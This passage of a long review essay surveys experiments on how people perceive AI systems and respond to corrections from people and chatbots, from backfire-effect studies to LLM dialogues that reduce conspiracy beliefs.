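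McKee and colleagues found that people rated AI systems as warmer when they thought the systems' interests matched their own, much as the model predicts for human groups. They then varied how well those interests matched in a game with 1,040 players. Each player had ten tokens and chose how many to give to an AI partner, and each token given was worth five to the receiver. The researchers had trained some AI partners to give weight to the human's winnings and others to pursue mainly their own. At the start, after reading a description of their partner, players rated the most generous type 3.08 for warmth and the most selfish type 2.26. They also gave more tokens to partners they thought were warm, but how competent they thought a partner was made no detectable difference in the first round.

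After two rounds of play, the AI partner's training accounted for about 31% of the variation in warmth ratings, up from 9% at the start. The AI's behavior seems to have mattered much more than what people had read about it. A company that tells users its chatbot is on their side may therefore do little to convince them.

Earlier work by the same team comes closest to showing that people can like a machine less for being capable. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had people play a coin-collecting game with four AI players. Two were selfish and took coins that cost the human points, while the other two had learned to leave such coins alone. The researchers made one player in each pair clumsy by having it fumble about half its moves. People preferred both considerate players to both selfish ones, and they preferred the clumsy selfish player to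 the capable selfish one.

People need not be envious to dislike a skilful selfish player, who takes more of their points than an unskilled one would. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks a chatbot is politically biased should prefer that it argue badly, and should worry more as its arguments improve.

Siri and chess programs are poor stand-ins for a current chatbot, and studies of LLMs tend to find more warmth. *Humans Perceive Warmth and Competence in Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that people rated LLMs about as warm as other humans and more competent. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly 12,000 completions of the phrase "AI is like" from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, and used language models to score how warm and competent each one sounded. The metaphors were generally warm and competent, and their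 warmth rose by 41% over the period. The scores are based on the connotations of words, so "friend" counts as warm even if the person meant it sarcastically. "Thief" was among the 20 most common types of metaphor, and the people who chose it trusted AI less.

Slight evidence suggests that greater ability could eventually make chatbots seem colder. *The silicon service spectrum* finds the warmest impressions for chatbots of middling competence, with less warmth at both extremes. However, the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected became warmer while chatbots were improving quickly, which is the opposite of what this pattern would suggest.

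Overall, the ratings put today's chatbots closer to admiration than to envy. But the raters were describing AI in general, and no chatbot had just told them they were wrong. Ratings made right after such a correction would matter most for the question of resentment.

### Threat, anxiety and moral bias

People can find AI polite and still feel threatened by it. Psychologists distinguish realistic threats (to jobs, safety and resources) from identity threats (to people's sense of who they are). They also measure intergroup anxiety, which is unease about dealing with members of another group.

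Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues (2026), in *When the Source Is Artificial*, argue that AI resembles an envied outgroup because people are sure of its ability but unsure of its intentions. They showed 138 people, nearly all Italian and mostly women, a nine-second video of a basketball going through a hoop, and credited it to either AI or a professional. On scales from 1 to 7, negative emotions averaged 2.65 in the AI group and 1.88 in the professional group, and identity threat averaged 4.20 in the AI group and 3.53 in the professional group. Crediting the video to AI had no detectable direct effect on realistic threat, intergroup anxiety or willingness to use AI. Some people saw a flawed version of the video, but the flaws made no clear difference.

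A difference this large from a clip of a basketball is striking, but it isn't quite evidence of hostility. The emotion score counted a lack of happiness and joy as negative, so some of the gap may reflect people who were only less happy. Neither these researchers nor McKee and colleagues asked about envy, so the claim that people envy AI is an inference from where people place it on the map.

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tested which features make AI seem threatening. In four experiments with 2,702 people, they described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Autonomy raised the sense of threat more than sentience did, but it did not change people's views on AI policy, so feeling threatened does not necessarily lead people to support restrictions.

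McKee and colleagues found that people see a system as more autonomous when it acts without waiting for a prompt. A chatbot that interrupts a speechwriting task to dispute the premise does something similar, and might seem slightly more threatening than one that gives the same answer to a direct question.

Threat also affects how people treat an AI when money is involved. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) gave 400 Americans ten tokens each and let them send some to another player. The researchers tripled the tokens sent, and the other player could then return some or none. They described this player as a human or an AI, as skilled or unskilled, and as wanting what was best for the participant or for itself. People sent 4.85 tokens to a human described as selfish and 3.47 to an AI described the same way, but they sent almost the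 same amount to a well-meaning human (6.31) as to a well-meaning AI (6.32).

People penalised AI for having its own agenda, and more heavily than they penalised a human for the same thing, but they did not penalise it simply for being AI. Users may therefore react worse to a correction from an AI they suspect of having an agenda than to one from a biased person, but they may have no special objection to a machine correcting them if they think the correction serves their interests.

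Some people seem to object to AI as such. Ladak and colleagues describe a questionnaire for "substratism", which means giving AIs less moral weight because they are not biological, in *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), a set of conference abstracts from the European Association of Social Psychology. In five preregistered studies with 2,129 people, those with higher scores saw AI as more threatening, but the scores had little or no correlation with other prejudices. AI therefore does not seem to be just one more outgroup, because if it were, people who dislike human outgroups should dislike AI as well.

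### Other ways to see a chatbot

People may treat a chatbot as a tool, another common metaphor in the survey by Cheng and colleagues. People don't envy a tool such as a satnav. A driver who thinks the satnav is wrong swears at it and ignores it, but uses it again the next day. If people see chatbots the same way, a user will take a correction that contradicts a firm belief as a malfunction. The user will trust the chatbot less on that subject but won't resent it, whichever group holds the belief.

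However, people see AI as more than a tool. In studies with 30 participants each, McKee and colleagues found that people attributed more intentions to AI systems than to ordinary tools with similar uses, and were more inclined to be polite to them, although they felt no more grateful. Still, people may take an AI's conduct less personally than a human's. In experiments with 1,880 people, Miazek and Bocian, whose paper is also in the EASP collection, found that people judged an unfair decision more kindly when they profited from it. This bias was weaker when an AI had made the decision, partly because people attributed less of a mind to the AI.

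Being machine-like also has a drawback. Schulman and colleagues, in the same collection, found that people expect AI to perform more consistently than humans do, so their opinion of it shifts more when its performance changes. An answer that looks like a blunder could therefore reduce trust in a chatbot more than it would reduce trust in a human expert. A run of good answers should also restore trust in the chatbot faster.

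AI may also be too varied to count as one group. *Mapping AI Perception*, a preregistered study of 123 people, found that participants sorted AIs into distinct clusters. The main dimensions were competence and "subjectivity", meaning how well an AI can simulate having experiences. Subjectivity is not the same as warmth, so the model for human groups may need changes before it applies to AI.

If people see AI as one outgroup, those who resent Grok for correcting them should also think less of other AI systems, such as a translation app, whereas if they judge each AI separately, they should not. Experiments by Pauketat and colleagues suggest that attitudes spread to some extent, because people who read about one autonomous AI then saw AI in general as more of a threat. A direct test would be to have one chatbot correct people and then ask them to rate a different one.

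A more basic problem for the envy theory is that no rival group gains when a chatbot is right. If a Democrat wins an argument about tax cuts, Democrats gain a little standing at Republicans' expense, but no community of chatbots gains votes or status in the same way. Without that competition, the model gives no reason to expect people to see the chatbot as cold.

At work, people can lose something to AI, as an illustrator does when clients switch to an image generator. If envy drives resentment of AI, people in the illustrator's position should resent it most. An AI's correction about tax cuts should then bother a retired illustrator with a secure pension much less than a working one, even if both are equally attached to the belief being corrected.

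Finally, people may see the chatbot as a proxy for the company that made it or for a political side. Wingen and colleagues report four studies in the EASP collection, with 1,752 people in the United States and Germany, in which people trusted an LLM more when they thought its politics were close to their own. Trust shifted when the researchers changed the ideology they attributed to the model, so the relationship was partly causal. On this reading, Victor thinks this particular chatbot speaks for the other party, but he has nothing against AI in general. He would take the same correction better from a chatbot he believed to be conservative.

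Research on regulation supports the same conclusion. Veitch and colleagues, also in the EASP collection, found that warnings about a rival group's AI development made people more willing to accept repealing safety rules. This response makes more sense if people saw AI as a weapon belonging to one human side or another than if they saw AI itself as the rival.

The proxy reading also implies that people should blame the AI's owner, but the results depend on whether people have dealt with the AI directly. De Mello and Inzlicht found that people who thought about an AI's wrongdoing in the abstract wanted to punish its creators first. People who had just dealt with an AI that wronged them took tokens away from the AI itself, even though they knew it would not be aware of the punishment. A corrected user might likewise insult the chatbot immediately and blame the company later, so a researcher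 who asks about only one of these reactions could miss some of the resentment.

For contested group beliefs, the proxy reading seems better supported than the envy theory, because people's trust in an AI changed when researchers changed its apparent politics. The proxy reading predicts that resentment will divide along party lines and will shift when a chatbot's owner or reputation changes. If it is right, the closest human precedent for an unwelcome answer from a chatbot is a correction from a political opponent.

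## Experiments on corrections made by people

Researchers were testing corrections for years before chatbots made any. For most of that time, they debated whether telling people they are wrong makes them believe the error more firmly. The evidence is now fairly clear that it usually doesn't. Fewer researchers have studied what people think of whoever corrected them, and those results are less reassuring.

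### Two backfires in five experiments

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published the article that made the backfire effect famous. They ran five experiments with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. Each student read a mock news story in which a public figure made a dubious claim. For some students, chosen at random, the story also included a passage debunking the claim. All the students then rated how much they agreed with the claim.

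One story quoted President George W. Bush defending the Iraq war. Some students also read a correction, which described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded. Of the 130 students, 33 were conservatives. Among the conservatives, 32% of those who read only the story agreed that Iraq had had the weapons, compared with 64% of those who also read the correction. Among the other students, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it.

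The second backfire concerned Bush's claim that his tax cuts had helped to increase government revenue. According to the correction, revenue fell after the first cuts in 2001 and had not recovered by 2004. Among the 60 conservatives in this experiment, agreement with Bush was 36% without the correction and 67% with it.

Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who dislike a correction think of arguments against it, and so can end up with more reasons to believe the original claim than they had before.

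These effects are very large, and they come from very small groups. By a rough calculation, the 32-point gap among conservatives on Iraq has a margin of error of about 33 points, though the original analysis, which used every student and the full range of answers, did find it statistically significant. The wording of the question may also have mattered. Students had to say whether Iraq had the weapons but Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed them just before the invasion. Someone who still thought the weapons existed, and had just read that nobody found any, might agree with that statement as a way of making sense of the correction. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the test in 2006 with a simpler story and question, the correction worked on conservatives.

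The other experiments produced no backfire either. But many journalists took Nyhan and Reifler's article to mean that facts don't change people's minds. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) cites an ABC News report claiming that people ignore or twist any fact that contradicts their beliefs, and objects that he and Reifler did not make such a general claim.

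### Bigger samples, no backfire

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) showed over 10,100 people corrections on 52 issues across five experiments. They chose polarised issues, where backfire seemed most likely, but none of the corrections backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), the corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

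An early draft of Wood and Porter's paper covered 36 issues and found one backfire, again on Iraq's weapons (Poynter, 2016). Wood and Porter then tried a simpler wording, as Nyhan and Reifler had done, and reported no backfires in their final paper.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, tested for backlash when tempers were high. In June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, they ran an experiment on a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. They randomly assigned each person to see graphs about gun laws and gun deaths that favoured stricter laws, graphs that counted against them, or no graphs. People who changed their views moved, on average, in the direction of the evidence, whichever side they had started on.

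Two further experiments covered the minimum wage (1,169 participants) and the death penalty (686 participants). These counts come from *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, a later list of corrections that does not change the conclusions. Evidence against the death penalty lowered support for it by about a third of a scale point among its supporters, whereas a backlash would have raised their support. The evidence had no clear effect on opponents of the death penalty.

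These averages can't show that nobody backfired. Each person either sees the evidence or doesn't, so researchers never learn how that person would have answered otherwise. A few people may have backfired even when their group's average moves the right way, though some must have if it moves the wrong way. As a partial check, Guess and Coppock suggest looking at how spread out the answers are, since the spread should grow if the evidence persuades some people and backfires on others. They saw no such widening in the gun study, although a corrigendum later changed the standard deviations they had published. They conclude that backlash is "the exception, not the rule".

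### How an unreliable question can mimic backfire

Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, reviewed the studies that did report backfire. Of the reported backfires, 81% came from studies that measured belief with a single question. Studies that used one question found backfire 37% of the time, compared with 8% for studies that used several. If backfire were common, better measurement should make it easier to find.

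One way to get a false backfire is regression to the mean, which is the tendency of an extreme answer to be followed by a more ordinary one. Take a question on which people average 60 out of 100, and let *r* be the correlation between their answers on two occasions, a standard measure of reliability. If nobody corrects them in between, and answers are equally spread out both times, people who first answered 20 should average

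60 + *r* × (20 − 60)

the second time. Swire-Thompson and colleagues illustrate the problem with simulated questions whose reliability is 0.85 and 0.40. On the first, people who answered 20 would drift up to 26. On the second they would drift up to 44.

If a correction then lowers everyone's belief by ten points, these people end at 16 on the reliable question, which looks like a small success, and at 34 on the unreliable one. On the unreliable question, a researcher with no control group would report that the correction backfired by 14 points, even though it worked. The same error makes corrections of firm believers look more effective than they are, because people who first answered 100 on the unreliable question would fall to 76 without any correction.

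Noise and small subgroups are more likely explanations for the Iraq result than regression to the mean, which can't explain it because Nyhan and Reifler measured belief only once and compared separate groups. Swire-Thompson and colleagues point out that almost all backfires of this kind appear in subgroups, and that the subgroup changes from study to study. In one it was Republicans with a strong interest in politics, and in another it was Sarah Palin's more knowledgeable supporters. A researcher who looks at enough subgroups will find one whose beliefs moved away from the correction.

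The review also addresses the worry that repeating a myth to correct it makes the myth more familiar, and so more believable. A meta-analysis of ten studies found no significant difference between corrections that repeated the myth and corrections that didn't. A corrector can therefore say plainly which claim is false.

Distrust of the corrector might still produce a real backfire. The experiments in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* included a correction from a source that participants had reason to doubt. One participant wrote that if "they" said a sports arena had not caused the government's deficit, then it probably had. After this correction, participants relied more on the false claim in their written answers, but not in their ratings. Someone reasoning by Bayes' rule could respond this way without any loyalty to a group.

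### Why false beliefs last if corrections work

By 2021 Nyhan had come to see backfire as extremely rare in practice, and he says that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. He still has to explain why some false beliefs persist. In 2015, twelve years after the invasion of Iraq, 42% of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction there.

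Part of his answer is that corrections wear off. When Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States. By 2012 the share had dropped back to its earlier level. Politicians and sympathetic media kept repeating the myth, while most people heard the correction once.

Corrections also rarely reach the people who need them. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Chatbots might reach more of these people, because someone who mentions a false claim to a chatbot can get the correction immediately. It is less clear that chatbots' corrections would last longer if the person then goes back to a political party or news channel that repeats the claim every day.

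### Arguments against what people care about most

Defenders of the backfire effect still had one good objection, which was that researchers choose the issues, and a participant who doesn't much care about the minimum wage has no reason to defend a view about it. Yamil Velez, who trained at Stony Brook University under two leading theorists of motivated reasoning, recalls in New Instruments' *The Fairest Test* that he could imagine them raising this objection. He wanted to give their theory the most generous test he could.

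Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, therefore asked people to name a political issue they cared deeply about and state their position. GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, then wrote arguments against that position. Participants named 66 different topics. In the second experiment, most of those surveyed had held their view for over four years, and their certainty averaged 96 on a scale from 0 to 100.

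That certainty left little room for a rise, so Velez and Liu built two new scales for the last two experiments. "Defence" measures willingness to argue for the position in settings such as a public interview, and "extremity" measures willingness to make sacrifices for it.

| Experiment | People | What they read | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,782 | Four one-sentence arguments for, against or mixed | Attitude strength did not change. Certainty fell by 0.9 points out of 100 in one group that read mixed arguments |
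| 2 | 1,137 | The same, a week after a first survey | Strength did not change. Certainty fell slightly in some groups |
| 3 | 2,000 recruited | A civil but passionate paragraph against their position, or an unrelated text | Strength fell by 0.51 on a seven-point scale. Certainty did not change |
| 4 | 2,017 | A hostile paragraph, or an unrelated text | Defence rose by 0.19 and extremity by 0.18 |
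| 5 | 1,922 | A civil paragraph, a hostile one, or an unrelated text | Civil: defence fell by 0.22, extremity did not clearly change. Hostile: extremity rose by 0.20, defence did not clearly change |

Attitudes hardened only when a hostile paragraph attacked a position the person had picked out as important, and in the fifth experiment they hardened on only one of the two scales. For example, a participant who favoured free public universities read that the idea was absurd and that it was time to stop expecting handouts. Civil arguments against such positions either had no effect or softened them. In the third experiment the most politically knowledgeable people softened most, which is further evidence against the view that sophisticated people are the best at resisting.

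The fifth experiment matters most because it tested both tones on the same scales. People who read the hostile argument were about 0.2 points more willing to defend their position than people who read the civil one. The two groups differed by only 0.11 points on extremity, which may well be due to chance. So it's fairly safe to say that a hostile argument loses the softening effect a civil one would have had, and a little less safe to say that hostility makes people more extreme.

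These experiments provide only limited evidence about correcting a contested group belief. Velez and Liu measured attitudes towards policies, not factual beliefs. Participants also learned only at the end that a language model had written what they read, so they weren't reacting to being contradicted by an AI. But the experiments answer the objection about issues people don't care about, and they suggest that tone matters more than depth of conviction.

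### Corrections from political opponents

If people think a chatbot speaks for the other party, the most relevant experiments vary who makes the correction. Nieman Lab describes three by Diego Reinero and colleagues, with 1,217 participants in all. Participants rated how much they believed a tweet containing misinformation, then rated their belief again after seeing a second tweet that corrected it.

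In the first experiment, the tweets carried the names of famous politicians such as Obama and Donald Trump, and average belief in the misinformation fell by 3.7 points out of 100. The other two experiments also included neutral sources. Belief fell by 9.3 points in the second, where the partisan sources were obscure officials, and by 5.9 in the third, where they were ordinary Twitter users. In these experiments, roughly half of participants moved towards the truth after a correction, a quarter didn't move, and a quarter believed the misinformation more.

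Corrections from political opponents were 52% more likely to backfire than corrections from people's own side. For example, if one in five people moved the wrong way after a correction from their own side, about three in ten would do so after a correction from the other. In the experiment with famous politicians, corrections from opponents were 93% more likely to backfire.

The figure of a quarter who backfired is probably too high, because some ratings rise by chance. But chance increases should be about as common whoever makes the correction, so they don't explain the difference between opponents and allies. The 93% figure is hard to interpret because the corrector in that experiment always belonged to the opposite party from the politician being corrected. Whenever Democrats saw a Republican make a correction, he was correcting a Democrat. Participants may have minded the corrector, or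 they may have minded that their own side was wrong. The second and third experiments are better evidence because they varied the corrector's party separately.

Other researchers have found that the corrector's party matters much less. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) tested 216 Americans on political headlines with warnings from a "Red Fact-Checker" or a "Blue Fact-Checker". Both kinds of warning reduced belief in false headlines across party lines, with no sign of backfire. *Processing political misinformation* tested statements by Trump and found that the source of the explanation (Republicans, Democrats or a non-partisan website) made less difference than the researchers expected. Nyhan and Reifler attributed their 2006 corrections to either Fox News or the *New York Times*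 and also found no detectable difference.

A sample of 216 could easily miss a moderate effect, so these results don't refute Reinero's. The kind of corrector also differed. Trump and Obama have an obvious stake in embarrassing each other, while correcting claims is a fact-checker's job, and people may give even a blue fact-checker some credit for that. Lee and colleagues found that the blue fact-checker was especially good at persuading conservatives that pro-liberal headlines were false. This fits the Bayesian account, because a liberal source has little reason to debunk a claim that helps liberals unless the claim is false.

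A conservative user's reaction to a chatbot with a reputation for leaning left may therefore depend on whether the user sees it more as a rival politician or as a fact-checker with known sympathies. On this evidence, the chatbot would be much less persuasive if seen as a rival politician, but only slightly less persuasive if seen as a fact-checker.

### Corrections in front of an audience

None of these experiments shows what corrected people do afterwards in ordinary life. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues studied this on Twitter, as MIT News describes in *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?* They found 2,000 users of varied politics who had shared one of 11 false news stories, such as the claim that Ukraine gave the Clinton Foundation more money than any other country did. Automated accounts that looked like real people then replied, gently saying that the article might not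 be true and linking to a debunking by the fact-checking website Snopes.

Over the next 24 hours, the news sources these users retweeted were about 1% lower in quality and over 1% more partisan, and the language in their retweets was about 3% more toxic. The tweets they wrote themselves did not get worse.

Revenge doesn't explain this very well, because someone who wanted to hit back would presumably do it in their own words. Hatred of the other party isn't a good explanation either, since the change was slightly larger when the corrector appeared to share the user's politics. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggests that public correction embarrasses people and draws their attention away from accuracy, and that this shows most in retweets because people make them quickly. The effects are small, and the researchers measured them over a single day. The results also don't show whether the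 corrections changed anyone's beliefs. Some users may have accepted that the story was false after clicking on the link, then shared something worse because they were in a bad mood.

Most people who receive such a reply ignore it. Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*, used similar accounts to find out what makes people respond. They randomised whether the account identified as Democratic or Republican, and whether it first followed the user and liked three of their tweets. Sharing the user's party made no significant difference to engagement by itself. Following users and liking their tweets made them more likely to engage with a corrector from their own party, but the results for correctors from the other party were ambiguous. In follow-up surveys, people said they felt more obliged to respond to someone who follows them.

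Engagement here includes angry replies, so it doesn't measure acceptance. But the result does suggest that people respond to corrections partly out of ordinary politeness, and feel they owe less of it to a stranger who corrects them unprompted. If so, they would feel they owe the least to an automated account that corrects strangers, which may be part of why users insult Grok for doing it.

The wording of the verdict also seems to matter. Chang (2026), in *Unmasking the Backfire Effect*, analysed three months of Twitter replies to fact-checks. Toxic replies were more common for unambiguous verdicts, such as "False" or "Pants on Fire", and for high-profile topics. Because the verdicts weren't assigned at random, the claims rated "Pants on Fire" may be the ones that already had angry supporters. Chang treats the toxic replies as a form of backfire, but they show hostility rather than stronger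 belief, and some of the people who wrote them may have been insulting fact-checkers long before these corrections.

### Distrust of journalists who say "false"

Corrections can cause ill feeling without politics or public embarrassment, either of which could explain the results so far. Stein and Meyersohn summarise two experiments that show this in *Readers trust journalists less when they debunk rather than confirm claims*. In the first, people read a real fact-check that either confirmed or debunked a claim about politics or economics, such as that congressional salaries had risen by 231% in 30 years, and then rated the journalist. About 22% expressed strong distrust of a journalist who debunked a claim, compared with about 10% for one who confirmed it. Readers also wanted more evidence before believing a debunking.

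The second experiment used marketing claims, such as a brand's promise that its cooking tips would save time. Few people have partisan loyalties about cooking tips, but readers again distrusted the journalist more when the claim turned out to be false. Stein and Meyersohn think people expect one another to be agreeable and hold anyone who contradicts others to a stricter standard.

Readers may instead have assumed the claims were true and marked the journalist down for disagreeing with them, much as Victor marked down his chatbot. Stein and Meyersohn concede that people are sometimes happy with a correction if they already disbelieved the claim, which fits this explanation fairly well. Because the comparison is between fact-checks that debunk a claim and fact-checks that confirm one, it also can't show how much of the gap comes from distrust of debunkers and how much from extra goodwill towards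 journalists who confirm a claim. Even among readers of a debunking, nearly four in five expressed no strong distrust.

The result is still a problem for a truthful AI, because a chatbot that confirms most of what users say would look more trustworthy than one that corrects them, even when politics is not involved. The company that builds it would see the difference in its ratings.

### Believing a correction and disliking it

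Hardly any of these researchers measured belief and ill feeling in the same people. Nyhan mentions experiments, including one he helped run on Trump's claims about crime, in which people answered more accurately after a correction but also said they distrusted the information that had changed their minds. They resemble Ruth, who gave up her claim about tax cuts and thought less of the chatbot that talked her out of it, though it isn't known how common such people are.

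Experiments covering dozens of issues and many thousands of people have firmly established that corrections on average move beliefs towards the evidence, usually by a modest amount. Groups that move the other way are rare enough that a researcher who finds one should first suspect a flaw in the questionnaire. The evidence that correcting people strains relations with them comes from fewer experiments, with smaller effects and shorter follow-ups, and nobody has shown that the strain lasts long enough to count as resentment. But it appeared even after polite corrections and on non-political subjects, so people who correct others can't expect to avoid it just by being courteous and right.

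## Experiments on AI corrections: do beliefs change?

People usually become less confident in a belief after a chatbot argues against it. Since 2024, researchers have found this with conspiracy theories, false headlines and rumours about election fraud, including among people whose party largely shares the belief. Most of the disappointing results come from chatbots that got the facts wrong.

### Eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo

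The best-known experiments are from Costello and colleagues in 2024. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an LLM from OpenAI, condensed the description into one sentence, and the participant rated how likely that sentence was to be true. The researchers gave the model this rating and the participant's reasons, and instructed it to talk the participant out of the belief. The researchers told participants that the chatbot was an AI. After three exchanges, which took about eight minutes, participants rated the sentence again. Four in ten participants had a control conversation instead, for example about whether they preferred dogs or cats.

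On a 100-point scale, belief fell 16.8 points more in the corrected group than in the control group in the first experiment (*d* = 1.15), and 12.3 points more in the second (*d* = 0.79). The points are a better guide than *d* because the researchers included only people who rated their theory at 50 or above. In the first experiment, about 27% of corrected participants finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Most corrected participants were therefore less sure of their theory afterwards but had not abandoned it.

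The drop in belief had not detectably reversed after ten days or two months, whereas the effect of fact-checks of the myth about Obama's birthplace wore off within a year or so. The drop may have lasted because these participants had worked through the evidence against their own reasons for believing, and perhaps also because nobody was repeating their theory to them every day.

In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers posted corrected files that September in *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and still show belief falling by about 20% and staying down two months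 later. The more detailed figures come from the original analysis and may change a little. Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

Belief fell less among people who rated their theory as most important to their view of the world. Their drop was 5.8 points relative to the control group, though the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to 11. Kahan's theory would predict a smaller drop if importance reflects group loyalty, but someone can care a great deal about UFOs without belonging to any group. Belief fell further among people who trusted AI and public institutions more, as the Bayesian account predicts, but the typical estimated drop was still about 10 points among those with minimal trust in AI.

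### Does it matter that the corrector is a machine?

People might find it easier to back down in front of a computer than in front of a person. Esther Boissin and colleagues tested this with 955 people in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, argued with each participant for two rounds. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points, and belief in other ideas that most experts reject by about 6, whichever label people saw. A more conversational tone made no measurable difference either.

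The test was somewhat weak, because only 45% of people in the "expert" group later described their partner as human. Neither label suggested that the partner was an enemy. Victor objects to his chatbot because he thinks it speaks for the other party, and Boissin says her team still plans to test an AI that people have reason to distrust. Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether the machine label makes a chatbot less persuasive. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* concludes that chatbots succeed "despite being perceived as AI", which suggests that people might listen slightly more to a human who made the same points.

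Boissin thinks it is the evidence that persuades people. She says a well-informed human could probably do as well, but would struggle to assemble so many relevant facts during a conversation. *Just the facts* describes a follow-up in which 1,297 people had one of eight versions of the dialogue with GPT-4, and the effect persisted in most versions.

However, the AI's claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, chatbots allowed to lie could substantially raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Instructing the chatbots to give only accurate information removed most of their power to promote the theories. A truthful AI would seldom find good arguments for a false claim, but users can't tell whether an AI is truthful from how persuasive its answers are.

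### Short verdicts

A fact-check under a headline is much shorter than a debate and less likely to address the reader's own reasons. The most discouraging result for this format comes from an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues with 2,159 people. They measured discernment, the percentage of true headlines a person believes minus the percentage of false headlines they believe. Discernment was 4.5 points lower among people who saw a ChatGPT 3.5 fact-check under every headline than in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Fact-checks written by humans raised discernment by 18 points.

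ChatGPT's mistakes explain much of this. It labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false, but only 3 of the 20 true ones as true. It called 4 of the true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13. Belief in the true headlines it called false fell by 13 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9. Its correct verdicts on false headlines had no detectable effect. The human fact-checks barely changed belief in false headlines either, and their benefit came from persuading people that true headlines were true.

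Readers don't seem to discount a fact-check just because AI helped make it. In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury ran three experiments with 3,978 people and labelled fact-checks as either human or AI-assisted. Both kinds made people better at telling true claims from false ones, even people with no particular liking for AI.

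People's existing views do affect how they respond to corrections. Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026), in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, gave 1,372 people a piece of misinformation about gun control, followed by a correction from an automated fact-checker. In their second study, they told some participants that the system was 67% accurate, roughly what people expect of AI, and others that it was 97% accurate. Participants who were told 67% continued to believe the misinformation more if it suited their existing views. This pattern was weaker among those who were told 97%.

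Amaddio and colleagues describe these reactions as biased, but people who followed Bayes' rule would behave in much the same way. Suppose one person thinks the gun claim is 80% likely to be true and another thinks 20%, so they start 60 points apart. If a checker that is right 67% of the time tells them the claim is false, they should end at 66% and 11%, still 55 points apart. If the checker is right 97% of the time, they should end at 11% and 1%, only 10 points apart.

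*Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) reports a finding with the same ambiguity. Americans who accepted the scientific consensus on climate change rated ChatGPT's answers on the subject as more credible. They may have been protecting their side, or trusting a source that agreed with what they already had reason to believe.

### A left-leaning chatbot and a right-leaning chatbot

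He and colleagues tested political mismatch more directly by building two chatbots from the same model, GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to reflect a left-leaning ideology. The other had the right-leaning equivalents. Both had to begin with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", keep the answer under 300 words and cite at least three sources, including a fact-checking site such as Snopes where possible.

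The researchers introduced the left-leaning chatbot with examples of its sources, such as the *Guardian* and MSNBC, and the right-leaning one with examples such as Fox News and Breitbart. Coloured badges marked each citation as left or right. The researchers did not announce the chatbots' politics, but most participants worked out which way each one leaned.

In the first experiment, 412 people rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. They then questioned one chatbot about four headlines and the other about the rest, and rated each headline again. In the second experiment, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it for all eight. The table gives the average change in trust.

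| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The experiment had no separate control group that rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot. But drift between the two ratings can't easily explain why trust in true headlines rose by about a point when the chatbot called them true and fell by about a point when it called them false.

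The chatbot's perceived politics made little difference. Chatbots that people saw as politically distant reduced trust in false headlines as much as chatbots they saw as close to their own views. The exception, which appeared only in the first experiment, was that politically distant chatbots raised trust less than more moderate ones did when they confirmed true headlines that favoured the other side.

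That exception makes sense on the Bayesian account, because a left-leaning source has an obvious reason to endorse a story that helps the left. By the same reasoning, a conservative should discount the left-leaning chatbot when it calls a pro-Republican headline false. He and colleagues found no sign of this, even though resistance seems most likely there. Perhaps the citations reassured people, or they had little attachment to headlines that were only a few months old.

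When people could choose between chatbots, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. A chatbot with opposing politics may be able to persuade people who use it, but most people would rather use one that shares their leaning.

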